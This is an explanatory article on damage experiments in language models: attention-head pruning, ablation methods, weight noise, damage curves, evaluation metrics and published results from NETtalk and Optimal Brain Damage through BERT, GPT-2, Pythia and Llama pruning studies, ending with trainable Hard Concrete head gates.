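# Head pruning and weight noise: what damage experiments show about how language models degrade

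## Attention heads, weights and the measurement of damage

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In a damage experiment, researchers take a working model, remove some of its parts or disturb its weights, and measure how far its scores fall on the same tests. Head pruning removes attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel. A model may have hundreds or thousands of them. Weight noise adds random errors to the weights without removing any parts. Some researchers run these experiments because a model with fewer parts costs less to run, and others because the pattern of losses may show how the model is organised. Both groups need access to the weights. Outsiders cannot prune a commercial model offered only as an online service, so nearly all the published evidence comes from open models, many of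 them small.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to the vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

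Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first from its attention heads, which work in parallel, and then from a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), which processes each position separately. So only the heads move information between positions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might carry something about "cat" to the position of "it". The head computes a value vector for every token, then averages those vectors, weighting each by how well the token's "key" vector matches a "query" vector from the current position. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

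Textbooks usually describe the last step differently, as stacking the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two descriptions are equivalent. If the large matrix is divided into blocks, one per head, the product becomes a sum in which each block multiplies the result of its own head. The sum is the useful form for damage experiments because removing one term still leaves a usable vector of the right size.

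Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attach a switch to each term:

MHAtt(x) = ξ₁ · Att₁(x) + ξ₂ · Att₂(x) + … + ξₙ · Attₙ(x)

MHAtt stands for multi-head attention, n is the number of heads in the layer, and Attₕ(x) is what head h adds when the layer receives input x. The mask variable ξₕ is either 1 or 0. With every ξ at 1, the formula describes the intact layer. Pruning head 5 means setting only ξ₅ to 0. Masking saves no computing time because the machine still calculates the head's output before multiplying it by zero. Deleting the head's matrices gives the same answers as masking and makes the model faster.

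Michel and colleagues use the smaller version of BERT, an open model from 2018. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each of the 144 heads can be kept or removed, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations. Nobody can test them all, so in every pruning experiment researchers have to choose which heads to remove first, and the result depends on that choice as well as on the model.

Damage to one layer also affects every later layer, because each takes the residual stream as its input. Removing one term that layer 3 adds to the stream, for example, changes the input to layers 4 through 12.

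### Switching a part off

Ablation means disabling a component of a trained model and observing what changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, call it the simplest kind of intervention on a neural network, artificial or biological. "Disabling" can mean several things, because something has to replace the component's output.

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 5.2 on the sentence being tested, averages 5.0 over a large sample of text, and is 4.7 on some other sentence. Zero ablation, which is what the mask ξ = 0 does, replaces the 5.2 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 5.0, and resample ablation replaces it with 4.7, the value from the other sentence. Zero ablation therefore changes the output a lot, while the other two change it only slightly, and zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training.

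The reasoning behind mean ablation is older than transformers. In *Skeletonization*, a paper of the late 1980s on trimming small networks, Mozer and Smolensky observed that a unit with nearly constant activity could be replaced by a fixed number added at the next layer. Such a unit carries almost no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps a component's average output and removes only the variation between inputs, which is usually what a researcher cares about.

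Resample ablation relies on a swap that Millière and Buckner call activation patching. In activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's output replaced by the stored value from the France run. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information about which country was in the prompt. In resample ablation, the experimenter uses the same kind of swap to measure damage. The model runs on the France prompt with one head's output taken from the Germany run, and the experimenter measures how much probability "Paris" loses. The choice of the other prompt determines what the test can detect. Two prompts about capitals differ in little except the country, so replacing the output of a head that handles grammar could have no visible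 effect, even if the model depends heavily on that head.

### Noise on the weights

Whereas pruning removes a few parts completely, noise slightly damages a great many, usually every weight in the model or in one chosen type of matrix. The experimenter picks a strength σ and draws a separate random number z for each weight w, typically from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Additive noise replaces w with w + σz, and multiplicative noise replaces it with w(1 + σz).

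Additive and multiplicative noise affect small weights differently. With σ = 0.1 and a draw of z = −1.5, additive noise subtracts 0.15 from a weight. A weight of 0.8 becomes 0.65, while a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.13, with the opposite sign and more than six times the original magnitude. Multiplicative noise with the same draw reduces each weight by 15%, to 0.68 and 0.017. It leaves a weight of zero unchanged, and at this strength it would need a draw below −10 to change a weight's sign, which in practice never occurs.

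For additive noise, σ means little unless it is reported with the typical size of the weights. A σ of 0.1 is mild where weights average 0.8 and ruinous where they average 0.02. Multiplicative noise scales with each weight, so a σ of 0.1 produces errors of around 10% whatever the weight's size. Because the draws are random, one unlucky sample can make a robust model look fragile, so a careful experimenter repeats the whole procedure with fresh draws and reports the spread.

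### Damage curves

A damage curve plots performance against the amount of damage, measured as the share of heads removed or the value of σ. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of two-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On a steady slope, the score falls about four points with each tenth of the heads removed, reaching 50% when none are left. In a plateau followed by a collapse, the score might stay at 90% until four tenths of the heads are gone, then drop to 55% by six tenths. In an immediate collapse, removing the first tenth of the heads, or perhaps far fewer, brings the score most of the way down to 50%.

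Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as damage grows, with no sudden collapse. If performance stays level and then drops sharply, an experimenter who stops before the drop can easily mistake the pattern for graceful degradation. A claim that a model "tolerates damage" can rest on either pattern.

One architecture can produce damage curves of different shapes, depending on the model's state of training. Michel and colleagues trained a small German-to-English translation model, with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, and repeated the same pruning test at successive points in training. After the first and second passes through the training data, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score. In this case, training moved the model from a steady decline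 towards a plateau, as the unimportant heads came to form a distinct group.

### What the scores register

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. BLEU, the usual score for machine translation in this literature, counts how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and the undamaged English-to-French model of Michel and colleagues scores 36.05.

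Other measures use the model's probabilities directly. The log-probability of a correct answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. It is 0 when the model gives the answer a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Perplexity is calculated by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in a text, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 0.25. Perplexity has no upper limit, and lower is better, so a damage curve in perplexity rises where a curve in accuracy would fall.

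Log-probability and perplexity are continuous, so they reflect even small changes in a model's probabilities. Accuracy records only whether each answer is right. If a model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.90 and damage lowers this to 0.55, accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls from −0.11 to −0.60. If further damage lowers the probability to 0.45, the answer becomes wrong, but the log-probability falls by only another 0.2. Accuracy therefore shows all the harm at the second step, even though most of the fall in log-probability came at the first. BLEU looks like a continuous score, but it can also miss such changes because it is calculated only from the words the model outputs, which can stay the same while their probabilities shift. A flat stretch on a damage curve may thus mean either that the model lost nothing or that its probabilities got worse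 without changing the score.

### From NETtalk to Optimal Brain Damage

In the 1980s, connectionists, who proposed to model thought with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, were already damaging their networks deliberately. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, built a network called NETtalk that converted spelling into speech sounds. It took a window of seven letters as input and produced the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights in total. They took a highly trained version and added to every weight a random number drawn evenly from the range −0.5 to 0.5. This changed each weight by 0.25 on average, nearly a third of the average weight of 0.8, yet performance hardly changed. Wider ranges caused a gradual decline. When they retrained a network damaged with noise between −1.2 and 1.2, it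 recovered much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the network "degraded gracefully with increasing damage" because its information was spread out and no single unit or connection was essential. Their published curve supports the claim of graceful degradation better than it supports this explanation. Noise of the size they tested leaves every unit more or less working, so a network might survive it while still depending heavily on one unit that nobody had removed.

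Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that damage to NETtalk offered a clue to how all complex systems of this type degrade, and that the clue would remain valuable even if NETtalk resembled neither the brain nor human psychology. Millière and Buckner credit this early work with the finding that networks decline gradually "like biological brains". The comparison persisted, and psychologists went on to damage reading networks as models of dyslexia, but Smolensky himself warned against treating connectionist models as models of neurons. His claim about general principles is also uncertain. NETtalk had one hidden layer and fewer than 19,000 weights, and only experiments on transformers can settle whether a model with dozens of layers, separate heads and a residual stream degrades in the same way.

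Damage then became an engineering method. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, worked on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes, with 2,578 free parameters, and wanted to delete as many of these as they could. The obvious plan is to delete the smallest weights first. They replaced it with an estimate of how much the error E would rise if a given weight u were set to zero. For a small change δu in one weight, the rise is approximately

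δE ≈ g · δu + ½ · h · δu²

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and h its curvature, that is, how quickly the slope itself changes. After training has converged the network sits at the bottom of a valley, so g is zero and the first term drops out. Deleting the weight means δu = −u, which leaves a "saliency" of ½hu². A weight of 2 in a nearly flat direction, with h = 0.01, has a saliency of 0.02. A weight of 0.2 in a steep one, with h = 5, has a saliency of 0.1, and is the worse one to lose although it is ten times smaller.

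Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size, and random deletion raised it so much that Le Cun and colleagues could not fit its curve on the same graph. Their formula assumes that the harm from deleting several weights equals the total harm from deleting each alone. This held for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the true error rose above the prediction, partly because interactions between weights, which the formula ignores, became more important. The network could do without certain weights individually, but not without all of them at once. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, later reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights, and their own method accounts for those interactions. By retraining after the cuts, Le Cun and colleagues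 could delete some 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, and keep almost the same performance.

They also found a clear case where two scores led to opposite conclusions about a layer's value. In an earlier, larger version of the network, they removed an entire layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on new ones, but the network misread a smaller share of the new digits.

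### Two reasons to break a model

Mozer and Smolensky wanted their trimming procedure to produce a smaller network that learned well and to help them understand what a network was doing. They put a gate on each unit, open at 1 and shut at 0, which is the same form as the head mask ξ. They defined a unit's relevance as the error with the gate shut minus the error with it open. To save time, they estimated this difference from the slope of the error at the open position.

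Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four on/off inputs, A to D, to switch on when A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. The network learned one hidden unit for the rule about A and B and one for the all-off exception. The rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, which is sensible, since the rule gives the right answer for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs. But when they measured relevance with squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that a person can describe in one sentence but that is wrong on one of the sixteen inputs.

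A pruned network that an engineer might reject may still be useful to a researcher who wants to know how the original works. Compression succeeds if the smaller model keeps its score, regardless of which parts were removed or why the rest works without them, so retraining after pruning is good practice. For someone studying how the model is organised, retraining spoils the evidence because it changes the damaged model before it is tested. Engineers also look for parts they can remove without harm, while researchers mapping the model need parts whose removal harms one ability and leaves others intact.

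Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk from several random starting points and got networks that performed about equally well with completely different weights. They could not find units in different networks that did the same job, but activity across many units was grouped similarly each time, with vowels clearly separated from consonants. If transformers are similar, a list of the important heads in one trained model may be little help in identifying those in another, even where both models divide up language processing in much the same way.

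## Removing attention heads from a trained model

In the simplest pruning experiment, the experimenter sets some of a trained model's head masks to 0 and reruns the same test without retraining. Any drop in the score therefore reflects only the missing heads and how the rest of the model handles inputs that lack those heads' outputs.

Most later studies of this type start from one by Michel and colleagues, who used two models. The first translates English into French, with an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. It has three types of attention, each with 96 heads (6 layers of 16). One links positions within the English sentence, another links positions within the French written so far, and the third, called encoder-decoder attention, links French positions to English ones. The English sentence reaches the decoder only through encoder-decoder attention.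 The second model is BERT, which has 144 heads. Before removing any heads, Michel and colleagues trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues published the result of removing each head individually from the encoder's self-attention, which links the English positions to each other. Of the 96 removals, 8 changed the BLEU score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. The largest fall was 0.53 points and the largest rise was 0.24. Their significance threshold was 1%, which would produce about one false positive in 96 tests, so perhaps one of the eight effects is due to the particular test sentences used.

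"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" concludes that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is essential because each test removed only one encoder head, leaving the other 95 and all the decoder heads working.

A harsher test masked all but one head in a layer, trying each head in turn as the one kept and reporting the best score. BERT did not lose a significant amount of accuracy at any layer, and its largest loss was about one percentage point. The translation model also lost little at most of its 18 attention layers, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to its best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the total. The loss was 1.55 BLEU for the encoder-decoder layer before it, 1.31 for the first encoder layer, and no more than 0.36 for any other layer.

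Choosing the best of 16 scores on the test set makes the result look better than it is, so Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment, picking the surviving head on one year's news articles and scoring the model on another year's. Keeping only one head in a layer still caused no significant loss in any layer of BERT. In the translation model, however, it now caused a significant loss in half of the layers, and the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU.

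They also checked whether the same heads mattered on different text. They compared news with noisy, informal text for the translation model, and two sets of sentence pairs from different sources for BERT. In both comparisons, the effects of removing a head correlated at above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have large effects on the other. A correlation of 0.5 would still leave three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so a head that looks dispensable on one test set may matter on another.

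### Ranking the heads and removing many

To prune heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed an order of removal. They ranked each head h by an importance score:

Iₕ = average over inputs x of | ∂L(x) / ∂ξₕ |

L(x) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on input x, and the fraction is the slope of that loss with respect to the head's mask ξₕ, which can take any value between 0 and 1. If lowering the mask from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.002, the slope has a size of 0.2, and removing the head completely should raise the loss by about 0.2, if the slope stays the same all the way to 0. Mozer and Smolensky had used the same shortcut with their gates. It is fast because one forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for every head, whereas masking heads one at a time takes a separate run for each.

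The slope also equals the dot product of the head's output Attₕ(x) with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A head therefore scores high if it adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that affects the answer, and close to zero if the direction makes no difference to the answer, however large the vector is.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign of each slope, which keeps opposite effects from cancelling out in the average. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.4 on one sentence and raises it by 0.4 on another. Without the bars, its average would be 0 and it would be among the first heads removed, even though the model's answers depend on it in both cases. With the bars, it scores 0.4. However, a head that makes the answers worse on every sentence also gets a high score and is removed late, so the ranking identifies heads with little effect but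 doesn't help find harmful ones.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply in both. On three smaller tasks BERT could lose more heads, up to 50% for judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, and up to 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) cites these experiments among the evidence that a majority of heads can be removed without catastrophic loss, but on the translation test and the main BERT test, Michel and colleagues found that most of the heads had to stay.

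Pruning heads in the order given by the single removals worked less well than pruning them by gradient score. This is a little surprising, because a single removal directly measures the effect that the gradient only estimates. The likely reason is noise in the BLEU scores. Most single removals changed BLEU by less than a tenth of a point, so much of the ranking was due to chance. The gradient score is based on the loss, which is calculated from probabilities and so reflects changes too small to alter a translation.

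The three types of attention in the translation model tolerated very different amounts of pruning. With only a fifth of the self-attention heads left in either the encoder or the decoder, the model still scored around 30 BLEU. Pruning more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads made translation quality collapse. The 20% figure is an average over the whole model, so it is a poor guide to how much pruning any one part can tolerate.

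Deleting half of BERT's heads sped it up only modestly. It ran 17.5% faster when it processed 16 or more examples together, and hardly faster when it processed one at a time.

The length of the plateau also depends on training. In the German-to-English model, a steady decline gave way to a plateau as training went on. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) dated the change more closely using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It tested how well two sizes (14 million and 410 million parameters) separated the meanings of ambiguous words. After about 1,000 training steps, removing heads selected for this task began to hurt performance more than removing comparison heads. In the smaller model, one selected head mattered earlier in training and another later, so a list of important heads can go out of date even within one training run. In the larger model, the effect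 was small.

### Why harmless removals do not add up

The effects of removing single heads from the encoder are not additive. The published changes in BLEU from removing each of the 96 heads alone sum to a gain of about 2.6, so if they were additive, deleting the encoder's self-attention altogether would raise the score from 36 to nearly 39. In the pruning curves, removing four-fifths of those heads lowers the score by about 6 points.

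Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose the correct answer, "Mary", leads "John" by 3 units, and heads A and B each add 2 units to that lead. Removing either head leaves "Mary" ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 1, so the model answers wrongly. The effects on the lead add up exactly, but accuracy drops only when both heads are removed. A large model has many heads that each contribute a little to an answer, so removing any one of them shrinks the lead without changing the answer.

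A continuous measure such as log-probability would expose that kind of hidden loss, but it would not help where two heads do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both copy the information that the subject of a sentence is plural, and the next layer needs only one copy. Removing only one head leaves the lead at 3, so even the most sensitive measure shows no change. Removing both stops the information from reaching the next layer. A ranking of single heads cannot show that the model needs at least one of the two. As Kadem and Zheng point out, judging components one by one assumes that removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present, and this often fails in neural networks.

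The gradient score has the same weakness because it measures every slope with all the heads in place. Removing the first tenth of the heads changes the slopes for the rest, and a head that ranked low because it had a duplicate may now be the only one left that performs its function. The remaining parts of the network can also change their output when a head is missing, which makes up for some of the loss. This self-repair is another reason a single removal often looks harmless, and it becomes less effective if further pruning removes the parts that compensate.

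Removing heads also changes the inputs to later layers. Setting one head's output to zero moves the residual stream slightly away from the values it took in training, and doing the same to fifty heads moves it much further. Le Cun and colleagues found a similar limit when they deleted individual weights. Researchers have to measure how many heads they can remove before performance falls for each model and each test, because the results of removing single heads don't predict it.

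### Larger models

BERT and the translation model are small by current standards. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's size changes how it degrades as heads are removed. They used the four versions of GPT-2, an open model from 2019, which range from 124 million parameters and 144 heads to 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. To rank the heads by importance, they trained each model further on transcripts of people describing a picture and recorded how strongly the gradients for each head changed. At each step, they then masked equal numbers of the most and least important remaining heads.

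Li and colleagues measured perplexity on descriptions of the same picture by healthy speakers from another group. In the smallest model, the logarithm of perplexity rose in an almost straight line as the share of masked heads grew. In the two largest, it stayed fairly flat until 40 to 50% of the heads were masked, then rose faster and faster. When they instead masked columns of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, all four model sizes degraded in much the same way, with perplexity flat until 40 to 50% of the columns were masked and performance collapsing after that. In these experiments, larger models therefore tolerated damage better only when the attention heads were masked.

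The plateau is more impressive because half of the masked heads came from the top of the ranking, but it may also mean that the ranking was poor. Heads were ranked by how much their gradients change during further training, which is not the same as how much the model depends on them. If the "most important" heads actually varied in importance, the procedure was closer to random pruning than its description suggests.

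The best-known figures from the study come from a different test. Li and colleagues used the ratio between the perplexities of each intact model and its damaged copy to sort 48 transcripts into those from people with dementia and those from healthy people. This worked best with 9% of the heads masked in the smallest model, then 24%, 54% and finally 90% in the largest, with an accuracy of 81 to 83% each time. The 90% figure means that a badly damaged copy of the largest GPT-2 was the most useful for telling the two groups apart, not that the model can do without 90% of its heads. Each transcript also changes the accuracy by about two percentage points, and Li and colleagues chose the best masking level using the same 48 transcripts on which they reported its accuracy. The perplexity curves are better evidence that larger models tolerate more masking.

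Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They tested six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". They removed the heads that retrieve the right name. To make the comparison fair, they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 units to the lead of "Mary" over "John", rather than removing the same number of heads from each, because these heads do more in some models than in others.

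In the smallest model, changes elsewhere more than made up for the missing 0.5 units, so the lead ended slightly higher than before. The largest model lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 units. Gupta and colleagues report that repair also declined with model size in OPT, another family of open models.

The two studies are compatible because they controlled for different things. Li and colleagues removed the same share of heads from each model, and in a model with 1,200 heads, that share may include many that contribute little to describing a picture. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed equally to the task, and the larger models recovered less of what was lost. A larger model may thus have more heads that a particular task doesn't need, but be harmed more by losing the ones it uses. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether either trend continues in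 much larger commercial models.

### Which heads go first

How heads are chosen can matter more than how many are removed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30, 50 or 70% of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, again without retraining. Under their magnitude rule, they removed the heads with the smallest query weights first, regardless of layer, while their random rule took the same share of heads from every layer.

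They tested two tasks whose circuits other researchers had already traced. The first, indirect object identification, uses the sentences about Mary and John. An answer counts as correct if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%. The second, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model must continue with a number above 32. They also measured perplexity on simple stories.

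| Measure and pruning rule | Intact | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John accuracy, magnitude | 94.8% | 51.4% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Mary/John accuracy, random | 94.8% | 36.4% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
| Greater-Than accuracy, magnitude | 94.0% | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Greater-Than accuracy, random | 94.0% | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Perplexity on stories, magnitude | 11.5 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
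| Perplexity on stories, random | 11.5 | 140.1 | 140.7 | 538.4 |

With 30% of the heads removed, the model was guessing between Mary and John under the magnitude rule, and it chose the wrong name nearly two times out of three under the random rule. Accuracy under random pruning then rose from 31.0% to 41.6% as more heads were removed, because the model's preference for the wrong name weakened, not because it recovered. That preference was still clear at 50% removal but weaker at 70%, which moved the score back towards the 50% expected from chance.

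Greater-Than held up better under the magnitude rule. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the task's circuit, which computes mostly in feed-forward blocks that head pruning leaves in place. When they removed feed-forward neurons by magnitude instead, Greater-Than accuracy was 0.2% or lower at every pruning level. Removing 30% of the neurons this way, with every head still in place, also produced the study's lowest Mary/John accuracy, 17.7%.

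Perplexity was a misleading measure of how well the Mary/John circuit survived. Removing 30% of heads by the magnitude rule only doubled perplexity, compared with a twelvefold rise under the random rule, so the magnitude rule seemed less damaging to general language ability. But it removed heads with small query weights, which included many of the late heads that write the correct name to the output. At 30%, it had removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads, and at 50% it had removed every head in the groups that write the name or adjust it at the end.

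Faumi and Sumanathilaka used one fixed random seed, so their random-pruning results could differ with another draw. Other work makes it unlikely that the damage was just bad luck. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which mainly studies memorised text, removing heads at random severely damaged language modelling on average over five draws. Removal guided by perplexity on a sample of text kept perplexity on that kind of text level or improved it.

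GPT-2 lost nearly half its accuracy or more on the Mary/John task when 30% of its heads were pruned, whereas BERT lost no noticeable accuracy at 40%. The gap is due partly to the different models and tasks and partly to how the heads were chosen. Michel and colleagues trained BERT for a task, ranked its heads by their effect on that task, and then tested the pruned model on it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used two rules that don't take any task into account. The 40% figure therefore applies to heads chosen with knowledge of one task, and is not an estimate of the proportion of spare heads in a transformer.

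Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measured how unevenly importance is spread across attention heads in larger models. They masked each head in turn in two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and recorded how much the loss rose on mathematical word problems, commonsense questions and school science questions. Masking a head occasionally caused a very large rise on a few examples, so they divided the examples into groups and took the median.

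Fewer than 20% of the heads in either model had high scores, although the paper gives no clear threshold for "high". In Llama, the important heads were concentrated in layers 11 to 14 and in the first and last few layers, and most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero. In Mistral, the important heads were mainly in the early layers and were spread more evenly elsewhere.

Sheth and colleagues, however, describe removing whole heads by these scores as brittle. Mistakenly removing a few important heads made both perplexity and reasoning sharply worse. They mention this as an observation from development and give no figures. Groups of heads in these models also share key and value matrices, so an engineer cannot always delete one head without affecting others in its group.

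They used the scores to guide the pruning of individual weights instead. They multiplied each weight's size by a factor from 1 to 10, depending on the importance of its head, and removed the weights with the smallest products first. With 20% of its weights removed this way, Llama scored 70.8% on the science questions, compared with 43.9% under Wanda, a standard method that doesn't use head scores. Wanda did better on the mathematical problems, with 72.1% against 65.4%, but it had scored only 59.5% on them with 10% of the weights removed, which suggests that the comparison is very noisy. At 50% removal, the head-guided method ruined Llama's general language ability, with a perplexity of 428 compared with 56 for Wanda. Single-head scores are evidently useful for light pruning, but they are a poor guide to what a model can lose when many weights are removed.

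### Removals that raise the score

Four of the eight significant removals in the translation encoder slightly improved BLEU. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, reported much larger gains in mathematics. They removed single heads from four layers in each of four open models, two of them specialised in mathematics, and tested every damaged model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems in seven subjects. Removing one head from layer 15 of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, raised its score in counting and probability by 16%. But removing one particular head from the first layer reduced the score to almost zero in three of the four models.

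The evidence for the gains is weaker than the evidence for the catastrophic losses. For each subject and layer, the reported improvement is the difference between the intact model's score and that of the best damaged model, measured on the same problems used to select it. The smallest model has 12 heads per layer. If removing a head had no real effect and just moved the score up or down at random, the chance that none of the 12 damaged models would beat the intact one is 1 in 4,096. Each subject also has only about 70 problems on average, so a few lucky answers can look like a substantial gain.

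SPRINT, a method built on this observation, provides a better test. It learns from 1,500 training problems which head to remove for which type of question. For each new problem, it picks several heads, removes them one at a time, and collects one answer from each damaged copy. It succeeds if at least one answer is right. By this measure, SPRINT did better than removing random heads and better than drawing several answers from the intact model, with the largest advantage when there were four answers or fewer. This supports the idea that different removals help with different questions, but the measure relies on someone knowing afterwards which answer is correct.

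Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, dealt with the selection problem by testing their chosen heads on examples that had played no part in the choice. They used three open models of about 3 billion parameters and four tasks: arithmetic, programming, everyday reasoning and yes-or-no questions about a text. For each model and task, they first masked every head on its own using one set of examples and kept the ten most promising. They then tried every pair and every group of three among those ten, and settled on the best combination before the final test.

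Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. Most gains were small, between 1 and 3 percentage points, but some were too large to be due to chance. With at most three heads removed, SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5% in arithmetic, or 131 more correct answers out of 1,000. Llama gained 6.3 points in arithmetic and 5.2 in programming.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter offer a possible explanation for why training can leave a model with heads that make it worse. They use a tiny attention model that learns two tasks at once, both with an input U that is either 1 or −1. In task A, U is irrelevant to the answer, so its ideal multiplier is 0. In task B, U contributes to the answer with a multiplier of, say, 2. The model has to use the same multiplier for both tasks, and the best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each task, or 2 in total.

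Ordinary training from small random weights provably concentrates this multiplier in particular heads. Removing those heads sets the multiplier to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4, so the total error doubles. Someone who tested only task A would conclude that the heads were harmful, even though training had found the best possible solution for the two tasks together.

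The single-head results on MATH500 contain what looks like this kind of conflict, though Nguyen, Bair and Kolter do not claim to have found it in the language models. Removing one head from layer 21 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised accuracy in counting and probability from 63% to 82% and lowered accuracy in precalculus from 66% to 59%. Each subject has so few problems that either change could be partly luck.

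## Pruning heads while training continues

Some researchers keep training a model while they remove its heads, so that the remaining parts can adapt. A good final score then shows that the remaining heads are enough for the task, but not that the removed heads were doing nothing. Suppose pruning removes a head that links verbs to their subjects in a translation model. The translations get worse at first, but after a few thousand more training steps, another head may have learned the same link and restored the score. The removed head would seem important if the model were tested without retraining, but dispensable if it were tested afterward. These results don't conflict, because the first test concerns how many heads the trained model was using and the second concerns how few heads could do the task.

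### Gates that training can shut

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned a translation model whose encoder has 48 heads, 8 in each of 6 layers. They trained one copy on 2.5 million English-Russian sentence pairs from WMT, a standard collection of translation data, and another on 6 million pairs of subtitles. They then multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ. The gate works like the mask ξ of Michel and colleagues, except that training adjusts it along with the weights.

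To shut as many gates as possible, training needs a penalty that grows with the number still open. The L0 norm counts the gates whose value is not zero. But training works by following the slope of the penalty, and the L0 norm has no slope to follow, because lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.1 leaves the count unchanged. The count drops only when the gate reaches exactly 0.

Voita and colleagues got round this by making the gates random. For each batch of training sentences, they drew a fresh value for every gate from a "Hard Concrete" distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can also give exactly 0 or exactly 1. The procedure draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range a little at both ends, and cuts off whatever falls outside. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and counts as 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and counts as 1, and a draw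 of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Each head has its own parameters φᵢ, which push its draws towards one end or the other. The probability of a shut gate therefore changes smoothly with φᵢ, and training can minimise

L(θ, φ) = L_xent(θ, φ) + λ · L_C(φ)

L_C(φ) = sum over all heads i of [1 − P(gᵢ = 0)]

Here θ is the model's ordinary weights. L_xent, the cross-entropy, is the usual translation loss, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words of the reference translation. L_C is the expected number of open gates. For three heads whose gates are shut with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, L_C is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.95 = 1.85.

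The coefficient λ sets the penalty for each open gate. At λ = 0.01, closing a gate permanently lowers the penalty by 0.01, so it reduces the total loss only if the translation loss rises by less than that once the other weights have adjusted. Raising λ produces a model with fewer heads.

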